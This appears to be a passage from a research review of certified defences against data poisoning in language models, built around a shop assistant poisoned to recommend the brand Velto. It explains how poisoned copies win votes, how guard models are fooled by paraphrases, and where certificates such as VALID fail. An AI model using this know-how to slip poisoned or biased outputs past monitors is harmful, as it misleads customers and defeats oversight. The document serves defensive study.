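Exact stability, the guarantee that no token changes, requires no judgement about harm. If poisoning cannot change the text, it cannot change the brand or the tone, or add a hidden message. The shop therefore does not have to know that Velto exists, list forbidden phrases or trust another model to classify answers.

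Stability certificates also hold simultaneously. Each one covers every attack within the budget, so if a thousand answers are certified for the same budget, no attack within it can change any of them.

The argument against stability is that it counts harmless rewording as failure. "Brooks is a good choice" and "I'd go with Brooks" give the same advice, but switching between them breaks the guarantee. This makes certificates for long answers very hard to obtain. Ghitu and Wicker's token-by-token votes certified only the first few tokens of a typical reply. An assistant may not name a brand until its tenth token, so an attacker could choose the brand without changing the certified opening.

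### The attacker's cheapest wording

A validity certificate rules out a particular text, so it allows harmless rewording. But proving that the assistant won't write "Velto is the best choice" proves nothing about "You could try Velto". Suppose 20 copies of the assistant each write a short recommendation and vote on the exact text, with ties going to the attacker:

| Text | Votes | Changes needed to make it win |
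|---|---|---|
| I recommend Brooks | 8 | already wins |
| Brooks is a great choice | 5 | harmless |
| Go with Brooks | 3 | harmless |
| You could try Velto | 3 | 3 |
| Velto is worth a look | 1 | 4 |
| Velto is the best choice | 0 | 5 |

If the shop lists only the last sentence, its certified radius is 4. If it lists all three sentences about Velto, the radius falls to 2, because the attacker can choose the sentence that takes the fewest changes. The radius for a set of sentences is at most the smallest radius in the set, so adding sentences to the list can lower it but never raise it.

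In this vote, the shop can also cover sentences it has not listed. Every text with no votes takes five changes, and a text with votes takes at most five, so the shop only has to read the texts that the copies wrote. Once it has identified the two that recommend Velto, the radius of 2 holds for every possible wording.

This shortcut requires the copies to vote on whole answers, but few copies will give the same long answer. Voting one token at a time avoids this problem, but "Velto" could follow "I recommend", "Many runners like" or many other openings. The copies must vote separately after each opening unless stability certificates guarantee that poisoning can't change the opening.

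Scattering also helps an attacker whose poisoned answers all agree. *SMSR* calls this the "consistent minority effect" and gives an example in which three clean answers with different wordings lose to two identical poisoned ones. In tests on an agent with one poisoned memory, the attack succeeded in 14 of 15 cases when votes were counted by exact text. Counting the same answers by meaning reduced this to two, but in a larger set of 450 trials the attack still succeeded 37.8% of the time against that method.

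### Voting on meaning

Giving each answer a label from a short list and voting on the labels solves the problem of scattered votes. For the shoe assistant, the label could be the recommended brand or "no recommendation". For a dangerous request, the labels "refuses" and "complies" may be enough.

In the example above, Brooks gets 16 votes and Velto gets 4. The certified radius is 5 for the brand, 1 for the exact text, and 2 for keeping out every sentence that recommends Velto.

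The ordinary vote-margin proof applies if a fixed rule labels each answer separately and the attacker cannot influence that rule through the training data. The labels don't have to be accurate, because the proof already assumes that a poisoned copy can cast any vote, even if it does so by writing something that is mislabelled. But inaccurate labels make the certified result less meaningful. For example, a certified "Brooks" is of little use if the labelling model also gives that label to "Brooks used to be good, but now I'd buy Velto".

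The brand that a reply recommends is fairly easy to label. Parikh's rules for identifying it agreed with a human reader on 87% to 97% of replies in three hand-checked samples. When models gave a recommendation and then had to pick one brand, 17% of the replies did not commit to any, so the "no recommendation" label is necessary.

Safety is harder to label. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models, which classify answers as safe or unsafe. One gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe. For each model, between 36% and 75% of the answers it confidently called unsafe had at least one rewording that it called safe. Training the models to give paraphrases the same score cut this share to an average of about 10% for the larger models and 7% for the smaller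 ones. Some of the rewordings may have changed the meaning, because the same small language model wrote and checked them.

Statistical bounds on a labelling model's errors offer limited help. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives such bounds from a sample of prompts and answers, but they hold only if later prompts and answers come from the same distribution. They don't cover a backdoor trigger that never appears in the sample.

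The shop also has to decide what text to show the customer. *SMSR* returns the first answer that has the winning label. If a poisoned copy generated that answer, the attacker controls everything about it except the label, and the customer might read "Brooks is fine, though most serious runners are switching to Velto".

A fixed sentence, such as "We recommend Brooks" or a standard refusal, avoids this risk but gives up free text. Alternatively, a model that never trained on the vulnerable data could write an answer for the winning brand, and the labelling model could check it. The customer's protection would then depend on both models and the vote.

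Asking each copy to reply with only a brand name would remove the need for a labelling model. But the reply format affects which brand models choose. Parikh found that the brand that models chose most often differed from the best-known one in 16 of 42 categories when they replied with only a name, and in 26 when they first gave advice freely and then picked a brand. A certified name-only reply may therefore not match the advice the assistant would give in a conversation.

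Votes on brands could also support a guarantee about many customers at once. A collective certificate might show that no attack within the budget can switch the recommended brand to Velto for more than 30 of 1,000 typical questions. This matches the harm better than a separate guarantee for each answer, because the shop mainly cares how many customers the attacker can influence.

The poisoning budget would still be small compared with those of known attacks of this kind. In an experiment by Draganov and colleagues, 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. Certifying a vote against 2,000 added examples would require so many shards that each would hold only about one example.

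### Limiting the probability of a bad answer

Consensus sampling limits the probability of any set of unsafe answers, so it covers all the ways to recommend Velto. But clean models may also recommend Velto occasionally, which weakens the limit. With ten sampling rounds, the limit is ten times the clean models' rate, so a 5% rate gives a limit of 50%.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting outputs into safe and unsafe leaves out societal harms and harms that arise over many interactions. Favouring a brand such as Velto is a harm of this kind, since no single recommendation of it is unsafe.

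Noisy training, which Liu and colleagues used for policies, could give a tighter limit. With ε = 0.5, poisoning could raise the 5% rate, averaged over training runs, to at most about 8.2% plus a tiny allowance. This would limit the attacker's influence without forbidding the brand, but developers would need to train a useful language model despite the noise.

These limits depend on the clean rate, which is easy to estimate for common behaviour such as recommending a brand but not for rare harms. After 1,000 harmless answers, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the harm rate is below about 0.3%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero on the harm rate for well-behaved models. Its method steers the model towards harmful answers to get a higher bound that is still valid. This can show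 that a finished model is riskier than it seemed, but it doesn't limit what poisoning could do to a model's next training run.

### Domain certification

In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) limit the probability that an assistant gives an answer outside its subject. A medical chatbot, for example, should not explain how to commit tax fraud, even if the user tries a jailbreak. Their method, VALID, combines a capable language model with a small guide model trained only on text about the permitted subject.

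1. The large model writes an answer of N tokens.
2. Both models calculate the probability of that answer. The guide does so without seeing the user's prompt.
3. The system returns the answer if the large model's probability is at most 2^(cN) times the guide's, where c is a threshold that the defender sets.
4. Otherwise, it tries again. After T failures, it abstains.

For any prompt, the probability that the system returns a given answer y is at most

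2^(cN) · T · G(y),

where G(y) is the guide's probability for y. An answer can pass step 3 only if the large model's probability of writing it is at most 2^(cN) · G(y), and there are at most T attempts. The prompt does not appear in the formula, so no jailbreak can raise the limit.

With c = 3 and one attempt, the system accepts a ten-token answer if the large model is at most 2^30, or about a billion, times as likely as the guide to write it. Suppose the large model gives each token a probability of 0.1 in both a medical answer and an answer about tax fraud, while the guide gives each token 0.05 in the medical answer and 0.01 in the tax fraud answer. The large model is then 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely as the guide to write the medical answer, so that answer passes. For the tax fraud answer, the factor is ten billion, so the system rejects it. A jailbreak that makes the large model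 more likely to write the tax fraud answer only increases this factor. Whatever the prompt, the system returns that answer with a probability of at most 2^30 × 0.01^10, or about one in 100 billion.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions with an eight-billion-parameter model and a 184-million-parameter guide. They could limit the probability of each answer in an off-topic test set to one in 100,000 while rejecting 15% of suitable medical answers. Accuracy on a medical benchmark was 73.4% without a certificate and 66.7% at that limit. When they lowered the limit to one in ten billion, accuracy fell to 47.7%.

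The certificate limits the probability of each text separately, so paraphrases are a problem here too. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of one in a billion for a system that answers ten requests a second, or about 315 million a year. Any particular off-topic text would then appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average, but a thousand different texts could together appear about 300 times. The combined limit for all forbidden texts of N tokens is 2^(cN) · T times the guide's probability of writing any of them. With c = 3, the factor 2^(cN) is about a billion for ten tokens and about 10^90 for 100 tokens.

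### From off-topic answers to poisoned ones

The proof makes no assumption about how the large model was trained, so it holds even if an attacker poisoned all of that model's training data. No vote-based certificate allows this. The defender can calculate the limit for any listed text directly from the guide, whether or not the guide is clean, but has to trust the guide for all other texts. Training several guides on separate shards and using the median of their probabilities could reduce this risk. As long as most guides were clean, poisoning could not push the median above the highest clean value.

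The guide also must not learn from the model it checks. In the medical experiment, Emde and colleagues fine-tuned the guide on the large model's answers. That was reasonable for keeping a chatbot on topic, but it would be risky as a defense against poisoning. Draganov and colleagues showed that a model's answers can pass on a preference for something they never mention.

VALID would also miss the attack on the shop's assistant because advice to buy Velto is on topic. Suppose the guide is 100 times less likely to write "Velto" than "Brooks" in a ten-token answer and treats the other tokens the same. With c = 3, the check allows a factor of a billion, so this difference would rarely matter, and the allowed factor grows with the length of the answer. To detect the preference, VALID would need a limit that does not grow with length and a guide whose own advice reflects clean training. The guide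 would also need the question as input because, as Emde and colleagues point out, "Once a year" is a good answer about tax returns but a bad one about showers.

In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a pretrained guide model of one billion parameters on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 answers on other subjects. Their best version gives each answer a single score for how well it fits the subject. It kept 72.4% accuracy on the medical benchmark at both limits, compared with 72.5% without a certificate.

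In the same test, they measured accuracies of 31.8% and 0.4% for VALID, far below what Emde and colleagues reported. A likely reason is that the test used a more varied set of off-topic answers. The certificate has to hold for the answer with the highest limit in the set, so a harder set requires a stricter threshold and leads to more rejections.

Their test on medical misinformation is closer to the problem of the shop's assistant. They reversed the correct answers to medical questions and had a model write convincing explanations for the false ones. F1, a measure of detection accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.80 for their best guide and at most 0.64 for VALID. The pretrained guide scored 0.72 without fine-tuning. The best guide had scored 0.99 on off-topic conversations, so on-topic false answers are much harder to detect.

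A pretrained guide is also a weaker basis for a poisoning guarantee, because an attacker may have poisoned its pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues' guide still doesn't see the prompt. Unlike probabilities, the scores in their best version don't have to add up to one across all texts, so the limits for separate texts no longer imply any limit on their total.

### Scores and structured fields

A quality floor like RobustRAG's wouldn't stop the attack on the shop's assistant either. Advice to buy Velto can be clear, polite and helpful, so a scoring model may rate it as highly as advice to buy Brooks. The scoring model may also be biased towards certain brands. One of the pipelines Parikh studied used GPT-4o to judge which answers were better. Preference training then made the model eight percentage points more likely to pick the brand GPT-4o recommends.

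A guarantee is easier to define when the assistant places an order. The order has separate fields for brand, size and price, and a change in any of them matters, so exact stability is the right standard. The fields also have few possible values, so votes concentrate, and Ghitu and Wicker obtained their largest certificates for tool calls.

They also suggest showing users how secure each part of a tool call is. In their example, an assistant at a financial firm proposes a payment to a client. The interface shows how much poisoning each part of the call can withstand and marks weak parts in red. The employee can then briefly check a detail such as an uncertified amount, and the system doesn't have to block the payment.

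Certifying the order does not protect the conversation that leads to it. A poisoned assistant could persuade a customer to ask for Velto shoes, and the certified tool call would then order them as requested.
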